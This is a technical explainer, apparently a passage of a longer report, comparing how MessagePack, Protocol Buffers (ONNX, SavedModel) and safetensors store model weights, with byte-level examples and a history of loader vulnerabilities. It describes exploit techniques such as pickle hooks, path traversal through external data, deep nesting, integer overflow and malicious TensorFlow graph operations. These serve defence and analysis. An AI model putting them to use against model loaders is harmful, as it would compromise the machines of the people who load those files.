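On loading, the MessagePack library calls a Flax function, the extension hook, for each extension it meets. The hook parses the 30 bytes as a separate message, reads the 16 bytes of data as four 32-bit numbers and arranges them in two rows of two. If the file gave the shape as [2, 3], NumPy would raise an error, because four numbers cannot fill six places. The name "float32" doesn't record the byte order, so a checkpoint saved on one of the rare machines that put the most significant byte first would load on an ordinary machine with the wrong values and no error.

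This gives the program a dictionary of arrays. To recover a model object, the program has to build one with the right structure, and Flax makes a copy of it with the loaded values in place. Flax's *Save and load checkpoints* explains that functions and complex objects such as the optimiser cannot go into the file, so the program's code has to create them. For example, JAX's `Partial` type bundles a function with some of its arguments. Flax saves only the arguments, whereas a pickle would also name the function in the file. When loading, Flax takes the function from the object that the program built.

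Flax does little to check that the arrays fit the model. It checks that every expected dictionary key is present and that lists have the right length, but it ignores extra dictionary entries and doesn't compare the arrays' shapes or dtypes with those in the program's object. A 3×3 tensor would load where the program expected a 2×2 one, and the mistake would show only when a later calculation failed or gave a strange result. An application that loads files from strangers has to check shapes and dtypes itself.

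### Arrays too large for one field

MessagePack stores a length in at most four bytes, so a binary field or an extension can hold no more than 2³²−1 bytes, about 4.3 GB. Some models' embedding tables, which hold a row of numbers for every word or other item, are larger than this. The Flax commit that dealt with the problem, *Add automatic giant array chunking in msgpack checkpoints*, gives the same limit in its message, but a comment in the code gives 2³¹−1, about half that. Flax stays below both figures by splitting every array larger than 2³⁰ bytes.

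An F32 table with 100,000 rows and 4,096 columns takes up about 1.64 GB. Flax flattens it into a single row of 409,600,000 numbers and splits them into chunks of 268,435,456 and 141,164,544. It stores the chunks in a dictionary with the original shape and a special key, `__msgpack_chunked_array__`. When Flax finds that key on loading, it joins the chunks and restores the shape. Joining them creates a new array, so the program briefly needs enough memory for two copies of the table.

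### Finding one tensor

A MessagePack file has no index, so to find the last tensor in a map, a reader has to start at the beginning and pass every entry before it. It can skip the data in each binary field, because the field begins with its length. But a map's header gives only the number of entries, not their size in bytes, so the reader cannot skip a whole layer in one step.

Flax's loading function takes the entire file as one block of bytes and decodes everything. This is fine for a small model on one machine, but wasteful when a model is spread over many processors that each need only a few of its tensors. The safetensors developers call reading only the needed tensors lazy loading, and Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* rejects MessagePack because it doesn't offer the control over layout that would make lazy loading fast. If the descriptions of the tensors are scattered through a file,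 a program may have to go through most of the file just to list them. Safetensors puts all the descriptions at the start.

### What JAX projects use now

Flax's guide says its old checkpoint functions would be deprecated after 30 July 2023 in favour of Orbax, a checkpointing library from Google. The old loading function still opens MessagePack files and detects whether a checkpoint is in that format or Orbax's. Gaffney, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Orbax* that Flax's approach failed to scale because it restricted object size, and that it needed different functions for one machine and for several. Saadat and Srivastava (2025) describe Orbax in *Orbax Checkpointing in Keras* as the recommended checkpointing library for JAX.

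An Orbax checkpoint is a directory. According to Orbax's *Checkpoint Format Guide*, JSON files describe the structure of the model, and the TensorStore library stores the arrays in a database that a program can search by name. In the guide's example, a 2×2 array has one database entry for its description and one for its data, and a few lines of code can read that array alone. Each process writes its own part of the model to its own subdirectory, and a final step merges the indexes without copying the data. An earlier version of the format used MessagePack to store the structure of the model, but not its arrays, in a file that Orbax's *Optimized Checkpointing with Tensorstore* lists as a "legacy msgpack file".

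The database makes small models load more slowly. Gaffney and colleagues compared it with a simpler layout that gives each weight its own directory. A model with 8 billion parameters took 22.9 seconds to load on average with the database and 18.0 without it. With 405 billion parameters, the database was faster, taking 59.1 seconds compared with 65.2 for the simpler layout.

Not all JAX projects rely solely on Orbax. eformer offers TensorStore for large distributed checkpoints and safetensors for smaller ones that fit in one file. nnx-ppo's *Checkpointing* describes a checkpoint that stores most of its state with Orbax but uses pickle for the keys of its random-number generators, because Orbax does not support them. Loading such a checkpoint from a stranger can therefore run malicious code, even if the rest of the directory is safe.

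### Hooks that lead back to pickle

The same thing can happen inside a MessagePack file. A program that stores tensors in MessagePack needs hooks to rebuild them, and vLLM's *serial utils* includes such hooks for messages between its processes. The program chooses the hook, but the file's contents determine when it runs and what bytes it receives. If the hook passes those bytes to pickle, loading the file can run code embedded in it.

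msgpack-numpy, an add-on that lets Python's MessagePack library handle NumPy arrays, has a hook of this kind. It works on maps instead of extensions. In the source code by Givon, in *msgpack_numpy.py*, an array becomes a map with five keys: `nd`, `type`, `kind`, `shape` and `data`. For an ordinary array such as "w", `kind` is empty and `data` holds the raw numbers. For an array of arbitrary Python objects, `kind` is the letter O and `data` holds a pickle, which the hook passes to `pickle.loads`. An attacker could put the 45-byte pickle that prints "hello" in that field, and it would run as soon as the parser finished the map.

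The description of msgpack-numpy on Socket, a software-security site, mentions this openly. It calls pickle "a fallback solution" and warns about the extra overhead, but not about security. It also recommends a function called `patch` as the easiest way to use the package. `patch` replaces the MessagePack library's own loading functions for the whole program, so any other package in the program that calls `msgpack.load` gets the version with pickle in it, even if that package's developers don't know about msgpack-numpy.

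A documented case involves RLlib, the reinforcement-learning part of Ray, a framework for distributed Python programs. *Ray RLlib MessagePack Checkpoint Restore Reaches msgpack-numpy Pickle Execution*, a demonstration on Hugging Face, found that RLlib in Ray 2.55.1 calls `patch` before it loads a MessagePack checkpoint. Its checkpoint contains an object array with a harmless pickle inside. Restoring the checkpoint in the normal way ran the pickle, which wrote a marker file to disk. ModelScan skipped the checkpoint because it doesn't support MessagePack files, but rated the pickle critical when it was extracted and scanned separately. Nobody has reported an attack using this route.

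Zhao and colleagues were right to list the MessagePack format itself as not vulnerable to code injection, but a user cannot tell from the .msgpack extension which hooks the loading program has installed. A companion page, *Benign MessagePack / RLlib Checkpoint Security PoC*, suggests rejecting object arrays. Flax refuses to save them, but that alone would not stop an attacker who writes the file with other software. Flax's users are protected because its loading hook never calls pickle.

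### False lengths and deep nesting

A parser without dangerous hooks can still run out of memory. MessagePack puts lengths before the data they describe, and an attacker can write any length. The five bytes dd ff ff ff ff are the header for an array of 4,294,967,295 elements. A Python parser that allocated a list of that size before reading further would need about 34 GB for the list's pointers alone.

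Deep nesting also takes little data. The byte 91 begins an array with one element, so a million of these bytes in a row describe arrays nested a million deep. A parser that calls itself once per level uses up its stack and crashes. GitLab's *Untrusted data can lead to DoS attack due to hash collisions* reports this flaw in the C# MessagePack library. It also describes an attack on maps. Programs usually store a map in a hash table, which is fast only while the keys are spread evenly. An attacker who can predict where keys will land can choose thousands that collide, so that each insertion takes longer than the last.

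Python's library has a defence against each of these, as MessagePack's *API reference* sets out:

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `max_buffer_size` | 100 MiB | limits the data waiting for the parser |
| `max_array_len` | equal to `max_buffer_size` | limits the number of elements an array may declare |
| `max_map_len` | half of `max_buffer_size` | limits the number of entries a map may declare |
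| `strict_map_key` | on | allows only strings and bytes as map keys |
| nesting limit | built in | stops with a `StackError` |

The restriction on keys works because Python changes the hashes of strings and bytes from one run to the next, but the hashes of numbers are predictable. Before version 1.0, the buffer limit and the key check were both off by default. Flax turns the key check off when it loads a checkpoint, even though its model dictionaries have only string keys.

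The length limits work best when the whole message is already in memory, because `unpackb` can then set them from the message's size. Every element takes at least one byte, so `unpackb` rejects a five-byte message that declares four billion elements. The library's streaming parser, `Unpacker`, can't set limits this way because the total size of a stream isn't known in advance. Its default limit still lets an array header declare about 105 million elements, and a list of that length takes 800 MiB. A server that expects short arrays can set `max_array_len` much lower.

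A model of several gigabytes exceeds the default 100 MiB buffer, and the library's README recommends turning that limit off for "large but safe data". But a model downloaded from a stranger may not be safe. A file can also need far more memory than its size suggests. An empty map takes one byte in the file and at least 64 bytes as a Python dictionary, so a gigabyte of empty maps could fill the memory of most computers even if every length declared in the file is correct.

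Hooks can weaken the nesting limit too. Orbax's MessagePack code, which closely follows Flax's, has an extension type for tuples. Its hook starts a new parser on the bytes inside, and that parser counts nesting levels from zero.

Parsers also have ordinary bugs. GitLab's *GHSA-6v7p-g79w-8964* (June 2026) described one in MessagePack's Python library that could crash a program if it caught a parsing error and kept using the same `Unpacker`. An attacker could trigger the crash with a malformed message. Version 1.2.1 fixed the bug.

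## Protocol Buffers in ONNX and TensorFlow

A MessagePack file can hold any map of names to values, so the program that loads it has to check whether the contents fit the model. Protocol Buffers, a format from Google, uses a schema shared by the programs that write and read the data. Two widely used formats for complete models use Protocol Buffers. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is an open standard for moving a model from the library that trained it to another program that runs it. SavedModel is the native format of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. Both store the model's weights and its computation graph, which lists the operations that turn the model's input into its output.

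### Numbered fields

A developer writes the schema in a text file, and a compiler turns it into classes for Python, C++, Java or another language. ONNX's message for a tensor is called TensorProto, and "w" needs four of its fields:

```
message TensorProto {
  repeated int64 dims = 1;
  int32 data_type = 2;
  string name = 8;
  bytes raw_data = 9;
}
```

The number after each equals sign identifies the field in the encoded bytes, which contain no field names. Protocol Buffers' *Encoding* describes a message as a series of records, each with a tag and a value. The tag is the field number times 8, plus a wire type from 0 to 5, which shows the parser where the value ends:

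| Wire type | Value | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a variable-length integer | integers and Booleans |
| 1 | eight bytes | 64-bit floating-point numbers |
| 2 | a length, then that many bytes | strings, raw bytes, nested messages |
| 3 and 4 | the start and end of a group | an older kind of nested message, now deprecated |
| 5 | four bytes | 32-bit floating-point numbers |

A variable-length integer holds seven bits of the number in each byte, starting with the least significant. The eighth bit shows whether another byte follows. Numbers up to 127 therefore fit in one byte. A dimension of 1000, which is 7 × 128 + 104, takes the two bytes e8 07. The first is 104 with its top bit set, and the second is 7. Tags use the same encoding, so fields 1 to 15 have one-byte tags.

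Developers can extend a schema by adding a field with an unused number. An older program has no definition for the new field, but it can use the wire type to work out how far to skip. Skipping the field is harmless only if the program doesn't need it. ONNX, for example, has fields that give the location of tensor data in a separate file. A reader that predates these fields would skip them and get a tensor with a shape but no values.

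### The tensor "w" in 27 bytes

As a TensorProto, the running example looks like this:

| Bytes | Tag | Meaning | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08 02 | 1 × 8 + 0 | dims: 2 | 2 |
| 08 02 | 1 × 8 + 0 | dims: 2 | 2 |
| 10 01 | 2 × 8 + 0 | data_type: 1 | 2 |
| 42 01 77 | 8 × 8 + 2 | name: one byte, "w" | 3 |
| 4a 10 00 00 80 3f … 00 00 80 40 | 9 × 8 + 2 | raw_data: 16 bytes, the values 1, 2, 3, 4 | 18 |

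Eleven bytes describe the tensor and 16 hold its data. The data type is a code defined in the schema, where 1 means F32. ONNX requires each number in `raw_data` to have its least significant byte first, so the byte order isn't in doubt as it is in Flax's files.

`dims` appears twice because it is a repeated field, the Protocol Buffers equivalent of a list. A writer can also pack both dimensions into one record, 0a 02 02 02, which also takes four bytes here. Parsers have to accept both forms.

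In an ONNX file, this message is nested inside the graph message, where a tag and a length precede it and bring the total to 29 bytes. A reader can use the length to skip a whole tensor in one step, whereas it has to read a MessagePack map entry by entry. onnx_light's *Protobuf format applied to ONNX* describes a reader that uses these lengths to load several tensors in parallel. But the file has no index, so a reader looking for one tensor has to step over those before it.

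### Comparison with MessagePack

The same tensor took 36 bytes in Flax's layout and 50 in the MessagePack map with named fields. Six of the nine bytes that ONNX saves over Flax come from replacing the word "float32" with a code. These differences are negligible in a model with gigabytes of weights.

The shared schema matters more, because developers can generate a TensorProto class for any language that Protocol Buffers supports, while Flax's extension type 1 has a meaning only in Flax's code. Unity's *Class TensorProto* documents a C# version for a game engine, ND4J's *Package onnx* documents a Java version, and ROOT's *onnx::TensorProto Class Reference* documents a C++ version for software used in particle physics. However, the bytes mean little without the schema. A general-purpose tool can show that field 2 of "w" contains 1, but not that field 2 is a data type. A MessagePack reader would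 at least show the field names in the 50-byte version.

The generated classes also check types. A program that reads `data_type` always gets an integer, whatever the file contains, whereas a program that reads MessagePack might get a string or a map and has to check. But the schema cannot express rules that relate one field to another. A TensorProto with F32 elements, the shape [2, 3] and 16 bytes of data is a valid message, even though its six values need 24 bytes. ONNX provides a separate checker for such rules, and its developers are still adding to it. The release notes for ONNX 1.22.0 list a new check that tensors with 2-bit or 4-bit elements contain as much data as their shape requires.

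The rules for repeated records can also produce invalid tensors. When a field occurs twice, the parser keeps the last value if it is an ordinary field and joins the lists if it is a repeated field. Two concatenated copies of the 27 bytes therefore decode without error as a single tensor with the shape [2, 2, 2, 2], which needs 64 bytes of data but has only 16. A security scanner that kept the first value of a duplicated field would examine different data from what the program running the model would use.

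Protocol Buffers also doesn't guarantee that the same message produces the same bytes. Different library versions may write the fields in a different order. Anyone who signs a model or publishes its hash has to use the bytes of the finished file, because loading and resaving the model may change them.

### Deep nesting

Deep nesting can crash Protocol Buffers parsers too. The most compact way to nest is with groups, which have a start tag and an end tag instead of a length. The start tag for a group in field 1 is the single byte 0x0b, so an attacker can add each level with one byte. A parser that doesn't recognise the field still has to read everything inside the group to find its end, because there is no length.

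In Google's Java library, the code that handled unknown fields followed such groups without a depth limit until the program's stack overflowed. Google fixed this flaw, CVE-2024-7254, in versions 3.25.5, 4.27.5 and 4.28.2. Google's Python library had a similar flaw, CVE-2025-4565, in which nested groups or messages could exceed Python's recursion limit and crash the program. It affected only the slower parser written entirely in Python and was fixed in versions 4.25.8, 5.29.5 and 6.31.1. Both fixes limited the depth. The Go Authors (2018) set the default limit in Google's Go library at 10,000 levels.

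A depth limit in the Protocol Buffers parser doesn't protect the code that uses the message afterwards. An ONNX model can define functions made up of other operations. Before version 1.22.0, a model whose functions called each other in a circle could overflow the ONNX library's stack. The file needs hardly any nesting, so it can stay within the parser's depth limit.

### Models larger than 2 GB

A Protocol Buffers message must be smaller than 2 GiB. At four bytes per value, that is enough for about 537 million F32 weights, far fewer than a large language model has. Flax avoided MessagePack's limit by splitting big arrays into chunks, but this would not help ONNX, because the Protocol Buffers limit applies to the whole message, not just to each field.

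ONNX's answer is to keep the tensor data in other files. ONNX's *External Data* defines a field, `external_data`, that replaces `raw_data` with a list of keys and values, all of them strings:

| Key | Value |
|---|---|
| location | the data file's path, relative to the model's directory (required) |
| offset | the position in that file where the tensor's data begin |
| length | the number of bytes to read |
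| checksum | a SHA-1 hash of the data file |

mmapped.blog's *ONNX introduction* uses a 1,024 × 10 matrix of F32 values as its example. The matrix's location is `weights.bin`, its offset is 262,144 bytes, and its length is 40,960 bytes (1,024 × 10 values of 4 bytes each). The offset is a multiple of 4,096 bytes, a common memory page size. ONNX recommends such offsets because they let the operating system map the data directly into a program's memory. On Windows, the recommended multiple is usually 64 KB.

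External storage makes sense only for large tensors. Moving the 16 bytes of data in "w" to a file called `w.bin` would increase the tensor's message in the model from 27 bytes to 30. ONNX's example code for converting a model sets a threshold of 1,024 bytes.

The model now consists of several files that have to stay together, and it contains file paths that the loader follows. The checksum doesn't protect against a malicious model, because whoever writes the path can also write a matching checksum.

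### File paths that lead out of the model's directory

An attacker can set the location to a path such as `../../../etc/passwd`, where each `..` moves up one directory. OSV's *CVE-2022-25882* (2023), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, gives this example. Versions of ONNX before 1.13.0 would read that file, which lists a Linux machine's users, into a tensor. Reading the file doesn't send it to the attacker, but a model can return a stored tensor as its output, so a website that runs uploaded models could give the uploader the site's files.

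The first fix removed the offending characters only from the start of the path. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2024) showed that the path `external_data/../../secret` gets around this because it enters a subdirectory supplied with the model and then moves up out of the model's directory. In HiddenLayer's demonstration, a program that loaded such a model and printed its tensors displayed a secret password. NVD's *CVE-2024-27318 Detail* records this as a bypass of the earlier patch.

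Further flaws of this kind followed in 2025 and 2026:

| Identifier | What could happen | Affected versions of ONNX |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2022-25882 | loading reads a file outside the model's directory | before 1.13.0 |
| CVE-2024-27318 | the same, with `..` later in the path | up to 1.15.0 |
| CVE-2025-51480 | saving overwrites a file outside the directory | up to 1.17.0 |
| CVE-2026-27489 and CVE-2026-34447 | loading reads an outside file through a symbolic link | before 1.21.0 |
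| CVE-2026-34446 | loading reads an outside file through a hard link | before 1.21.0 |
| CVE-2026-49114 | saving writes to an outside file through a symbolic link | before 1.21.0 |

The 2025 flaw was more dangerous than the earlier ones because it let attackers write to files. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2025-148* (2025), a crafted location could make ONNX's saving function overwrite arbitrary files. The victim would have to load a malicious model and save it again with external data, as a program that converts or compresses models might do.

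The 2026 flaws involve links. A symbolic link is a directory entry that redirects to another path, so a path without `..` can still lead elsewhere. GitLab's *CVE-2026-34447* (2026) traces one flaw to a function that was supposed to keep data files inside the model's directory and already rejected empty and absolute paths. A hard link is a second name for an existing file. OSV's *CVE-2026-34446* (2026) explains that ONNX's check for symbolic links missed hard links because they look like any other file. To exploit the flaw in OSV's *CVE-2026-49114* (2026), an attacker needs write access to the directory where the victim saves the model and must plant a link there in advance.

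ONNX used to depend on cleaning up the text of the path. As ONNX's *External Data Security* explains, the library now follows the path, including any links, and checks that it ends inside the model's directory. On recent versions of Linux, it then asks the operating system to open the file only if it lies below that directory and no link is involved. Because the system checks and opens the file in one step, an attacker cannot swap it in between. ONNX also refuses data files that have more than one name. Version 1.22.0 fixed a remaining gap between checking and opening.

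Programs with their own loading code need their own fixes. ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's program for running ONNX models, had the same weakness in versions 1.21.0 to 1.24.0, according to the security company Aikido, and version 1.24.1 fixed it. In February 2026, *Fix validation for external data paths for models loaded from bytes* closed a gap for models passed to ONNX Runtime as bytes in memory. In May the developers found that sparse tensors, which hold mostly zeros, had skipped the check entirely.

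Strict checks can also reject legitimate models. Hugging Face's download cache stores files in one directory and symbolic links to them in another. ONNX Runtime's *Enable Robust Symlink Support for External Data* reports that the path check rejected models stored this way, so the developers had to change the check to accept them.

Another flaw from 2026 was in how ONNX's Python code handled the keys in `external_data`. For each key, it set an attribute of that name on a Python object without checking that the key was supported. OSV's *GHSA-538c-55jv-c5g9* (2026), which covers CVE-2026-34445, describes a model that specifies a length of nine petabytes, causing the loader to crash when it tries to allocate that much memory. The entry also warns that the key `__class__` could change the object's type. That seems unlikely, because the file can supply only a string as the value and Python accepts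 only a class there. Since version 1.21.0, ONNX has ignored unknown keys, rejected negative numbers and compared the offset and length with the size of the data file before reading.

### SavedModel and the difference between encoding and content

A SavedModel is a directory that contains the computation graph in a Protocol Buffers file, the weights in TensorFlow's checkpoint format, and sometimes other files the model needs. The graph identifies each operation by name, such as MatMul for matrix multiplication. The Protocol Buffers parser reads this name as an ordinary string. When the model runs, TensorFlow looks up the name among its built-in operations and executes the matching one.

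Those operations include ReadFile and WriteFile. JFrog shows one model that reads the machine's list of users and another that overwrites the file listing who may log in remotely, which would let an attacker take over the machine. Both models are valid Protocol Buffers, and the parser runs no code from them while decoding. The file operations run later, when TensorFlow executes the graph.

A data-only encoding guarantees that parsing a file does not run code chosen by its author, but the decoded values may themselves be instructions that the program then carries out. TensorFlow's security policy lists Protocol Buffers, along with PNG images and CSV tables, among the input formats that are safe to accept from untrusted sources. But it describes models as programs, and advises users to assume that loading an untrusted SavedModel lets its author run arbitrary code. TensorFlow's developers do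 not regard this as a vulnerability, and they recommend running such models in a sandbox.

Although SavedModel and ONNX both use Protocol Buffers, *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) lists arbitrary code execution as possible by design in SavedModel but unlikely in ONNX, because ONNX graphs can contain only a limited set of predefined operations. These operations do arithmetic on tensors, and none is equivalent to TensorFlow's WriteFile, so ONNX's file vulnerabilities came from its external data, not its graphs. The protection depends on the program that runs the model, however, because users can add operations to ONNX from external libraries.

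In *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, Nabeel and Starov (2025) consider SavedModel inherently safer than pickle because it does not directly execute arbitrary Python code. A SavedModel graph can use only TensorFlow's operations, but these are often enough for an attacker. In one of their examples, no operation starts a program directly, so the model is meant to write a script and set the machine to run it later.

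Saved models can contain other operations that access files or the network as a side effect, so blocking ReadFile and WriteFile would not solve the problem. Nabeel and Starov found several, some intended for printing or debugging, by searching the TensorFlow 2.18.0 source code with a language model and checking the results by hand. They report that existing scanners, which rely on denylists, miss some attacks built on such operations. *My model is malware to you* demonstrates the same kind of attack under the name TensorAbuse.

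Monitoring the model while it runs may work better. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) tested a monitor called RE-MOAT on four TensorAbuse models, which leaked a file, revealed the victim's internet address, planted Python code or installed a login key. RE-MOAT detected all four while they were making predictions, so a test that only loaded them would have found nothing. Four published models are too few to show how well the monitor would work against an attacker who knew about it.

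Sharing only the weights leaves out the graph, but TensorFlow checkpoints can hold strings as well as numbers. The security policy gives the example of a program that builds a file path from a string variable in its model. An attacker who supplies the checkpoint can then choose which file the program reads or writes.

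## How safetensors works, byte by byte

A safetensors file contains only arrays of numbers, a text header that describes them, and sometimes a few plain-text notes. ONNX files, by contrast, can point to other files, and TensorFlow checkpoints can contain strings that a program later uses as file paths.

Hugging Face developed safetensors so that PyTorch users could share weights without pickle. Version 0.0.1 dates from 22 September 2022 (Patry, Georges and De Kok, 2026). The developers wanted a file that could not run code and loaded at least as fast as a PyTorch checkpoint. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the risk of running malicious code was acceptable while machine learning was a young field, but not once model sharing became central to it.

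### The layout of the file

Hugging Face specifies three parts, in this order:

1. Eight bytes that hold a number N, the length of the header, with the least significant byte first.
2. N bytes of JSON text, the header.
3. The data of all the tensors, one after another.

The header has one entry for each tensor, with three fields. `dtype` gives the type of the tensor's elements, and `shape` gives its dimensions. `data_offsets` gives the position of the tensor's first byte and the position just after its last one, both counted from the start of the data rather than the start of the file. The header may also have an entry called `__metadata__`, a map whose keys and values must all be strings.

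For the running example, the header is this line of 57 bytes:

```
{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}
```

The library adds seven spaces to bring it to 64 bytes, which makes the complete file:

| Position | Content | Meaning | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 | header length, 64 | 8 |
| 8 | `{"w":` | name | 5 |
| 13 | `{"dtype":"F32",` | element type | 15 |
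| 28 | `"shape":[2,2],` | two rows, two columns | 14 |
| 42 | `"data_offsets":[0,16]` | data bytes 0 to 15 | 21 |
| 63 | `}}` | end of the JSON | 2 |
| 65 | seven spaces | padding | 7 |
| 72 | 00 00 80 3f … 00 00 80 40 | the values 1, 2, 3, 4 | 16 |

A reader finds the values at position 72 by adding 8 for the length field, 64 for the header and 0 for the first offset. The specification fixes the byte order and requires elements to be stored row by row, so the file does not need to record either order.

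This 88-byte encoding of "w" is the largest so far, compared with 27 bytes for ONNX and 36 for Flax. The difference is negligible in a real model. One of the library's tests builds a file laid out like GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with 160 tensors, 548 MB of data and a header of roughly 15 kB. Patry's notes call the choice of JSON "pretty arbitrary" and mention that people can read it and that parsing it takes very little time compared with loading the data.

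The seven spaces pad the header so that the data starts at a multiple of eight. Processors handle a four-byte number best when its address is a multiple of four, and some software requires this alignment. The library also sorts the tensors by dtype, largest elements first. If the file also held a Boolean tensor "a" with three one-byte elements, alphabetical order would put "a" first, and "w" would start three bytes into the data, out of alignment. The library therefore writes "w" first. Some older versions sorted only by name, and the loader still accepts their files.

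### What the loader checks

The main loader is written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, and the Python package is a wrapper around it. The source of version 0.7.0, in docs.rs' *tensor.rs* on a documentation site for Rust libraries, makes these checks in order:

| Step | Requirement | What the check stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The file has at least eight bytes | empty and badly truncated files |
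| 2 | The header length is at most 100,000,000 bytes | huge headers that would tie up the JSON parser |
| 3 | The file is long enough to contain the header | reading past the end of the file |
| 4 | The header is valid UTF-8 text | binary data in place of text |
| 5 | The header is JSON with the expected fields and known dtypes | malformed descriptions and unsupported types |
| 6 | Each tensor starts where the previous one ended | overlapping tensors and hidden gaps |
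| 7 | The size calculation stays within the range of the machine's integers | false sizes caused by overflow |
| 8 | The shape and dtype need exactly as many bytes as the offsets span | tensors with too little or too much data |
| 9 | The last tensor ends at the end of the file | missing data and anything appended to the file |

The loader finishes all nine steps before it returns a tensor, whereas pickle executes each opcode as it reads it. Several of the checks followed an outside audit. The first two findings in Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) were that the library did not compare offsets with the size of the data and that its size calculation could overflow.

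An eight-byte length field allows a header of up to 18 exabytes, so step 2 sets a much lower limit. That limit still leaves room for a million tensors at about 100 bytes per entry. The library applies the same limit when it saves a file.

In step 5, the parser accepts only value types that the loader defined in advance. A dtype must come from a fixed list, a shape must be a list of non-negative whole numbers, and the offsets must be a pair of such numbers. The header has no field for naming a Python class or function.

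The Rust loader is laxer than the specification in two ways. The specification requires the header to begin with an opening brace, but the loader's check for this is commented out. Version 0.8.0 deliberately permits spaces before the brace because the developers may later want to add padding there to align parts of the file with memory pages. The specification also forbids two tensors with the same name, but warns that some parsers may not enforce this. The Rust loader collects the entries in a hash map, which keeps only one per name. A header that describes "w" twice, with the same offsets but different shapes, can therefore pass, and another parser might keep the other description.

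Step 6 prevents a small file from taking up a lot of memory. The source code includes a test for this "JSON attack", in which the header lists ten tensors, `weight_0` to `weight_9`, that all point to the same 16 bytes. If a file had a thousand entries pointing to the same 1 GB of data, a program that copied each tensor to a GPU would need a terabyte of memory. Because step 6 rules out overlaps, the tensors' data can never add up to more than the size of the file.

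Step 7 deals with integer overflow. A 64-bit integer can't exceed 2⁶⁴ − 1, and in many languages a larger result wraps round to the bottom of the range, so 2³² × 2³² comes out as 0. An attacker could choose enormous dimensions whose product wraps round to 4. Four F32 elements need 16 bytes, so the shape would appear to match 16 bytes of data. A program that later looped over the declared dimensions would write far beyond the memory it had reserved.

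The Rust loader detects the overflow and rejects such a file. A separate C++ reader, safetensors-cpp, multiplied the dimensions without checking for overflow. *Integer Overflow in safetensors-cpp Enables Heap Buffer Overflow via Malicious Model Files* describes a 128-byte file that passed the C++ reader's validation and made a test program write outside its buffer. The format's specification was sound, but users also depend on their loader being written correctly.

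In step 8, the loader would reject "w" if the header gave its shape as [2, 3], because that shape doesn't match the size of its data. Earlier formats left this check to other code, so a Protocol Buffers parser accepts the mismatch. PyTorch's restricted loader did not check for this kind of mismatch until version 2.10.0.

Step 9 guards against polyglot files, which are valid in two formats at once. Zip programs look for an archive's table of contents at the end of the file. Without this check, an attacker could append a zip archive to a model, and a zip program would open the archive while a safetensors loader read only the model. Hugging Face overstates the protection when it says that requiring the header to account for every byte prevents polyglots. The loader doesn't examine the tensors' values, so an attacker could still declare the archive as an ordinary tensor of bytes at the end of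 the data, though the header would then list it.

The loader also accepts infinities and NaN, the value for an undefined result. The format has no checksum, so a damaged byte in the data produces a wrong weight but no error. The loader can't check whether the tensors fit the model a program is building, so the program has to do this itself, as with Flax.

### Memory mapping and partial loading

Safetensors usually reads files through memory mapping. The operating system makes the file appear as part of the program's memory, but fetches each page, often 4,096 bytes, from disk only when the program accesses it. The loader can then create "w" as a view of the 16 bytes at position 72. This is called zero-copy loading because it uses the bytes in place instead of copying them into a new object.

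Hugging Face acknowledges that no format avoids copying completely. A tensor on the CPU can use the mapped bytes directly if they are already in memory, but otherwise the operating system has to read them from disk first. A GPU usually has its own memory, so the program still has to copy the data there. With mapping, though, it doesn't have to build a complete second set of tensors in main memory first.

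Mapped tensors depend on the file they were loaded from. In version 0.7.0, the Rust function for saving to a file emptied any existing file of that name before writing. A program that loaded a model, changed one layer and saved the result under the old name could destroy data it still had to write. The developers fixed this in version 0.8.0 by writing to a temporary file and then renaming it.

The header also makes lazy loading simple. A program can locate every tensor by reading only the first eight bytes and the header. In the GPT-2-like file, it could fetch any one of the 160 tensors after reading about 15 kB. A MessagePack or ONNX reader would have to step over the earlier tensors first.

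Hugging Face's *Safetensors* documentation also shows how to load part of a tensor. `safe_open` opens a file, `get_tensor` loads one tensor by name, and `get_slice` gives access to selected rows or columns. Slicing is useful when a model is too big for one GPU and each GPU holds a share of every large matrix.

How well this works depends on how a program divides the matrix. If two GPUs each take one row of "w", the first needs the bytes at positions 72 to 79 and the second those at 80 to 87. If they each take a column, the first GPU needs the values 1 and 3, at positions 72 to 75 and 80 to 83, so its data are in two pieces. For an F32 matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the top half is one continuous block of about 34 MB, while the left half is 4,096 separate blocks of 8,192 bytes each.

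Before version 0.8.0, safetensors could return the wrong data for slices with a step, without raising an error. When it did the slicing itself, as with NumPy arrays, a request for every eighth column could return every column. PyTorch users with memory mapping were unaffected because PyTorch did the slicing.

### Loading times

According to Hugging Face, loading BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters released in 2022, onto eight GPUs took 10 minutes with ordinary PyTorch weights and 45 seconds with safetensors. The developers attribute the speedup to lazy loading, which let each GPU's process read only its own share of the weights. They also no longer needed a separate copy of the weights for each way of dividing the model between GPUs.

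The developers made this measurement themselves and don't describe the disks, the GPUs or the code that loaded the PyTorch files. If each parameter took two bytes, the model was 352 GB, and loading it in 45 seconds required nearly 8 GB per second. The figure reflects the difference between two loading methods as much as the difference between two formats. Lazy loading saves nothing when a model runs on a single GPU that needs every tensor, and the developers claim only that GPU loading is at least as fast as PyTorch's.

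Newer timings come from a competing loader's developers, so they are not independent either. *InstantTensor*, the loader's project page, reports that the standard library took 57.4 seconds to load Qwen3-30B-A3B, a language model from Alibaba, onto one Nvidia H200 GPU, while InstantTensor took 1.77 seconds. The standard library took 160 seconds to load DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, onto eight of these GPUs.

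Both programs read safetensors files, so the speed gap comes from the loading code rather than the format. The standard library loaded the Qwen model at 1.1 GB per second, which left most of the available speed unused. InstantTensor's 35 GB per second would require very fast storage or a file already in memory, and the difference would be much smaller on an ordinary disk.

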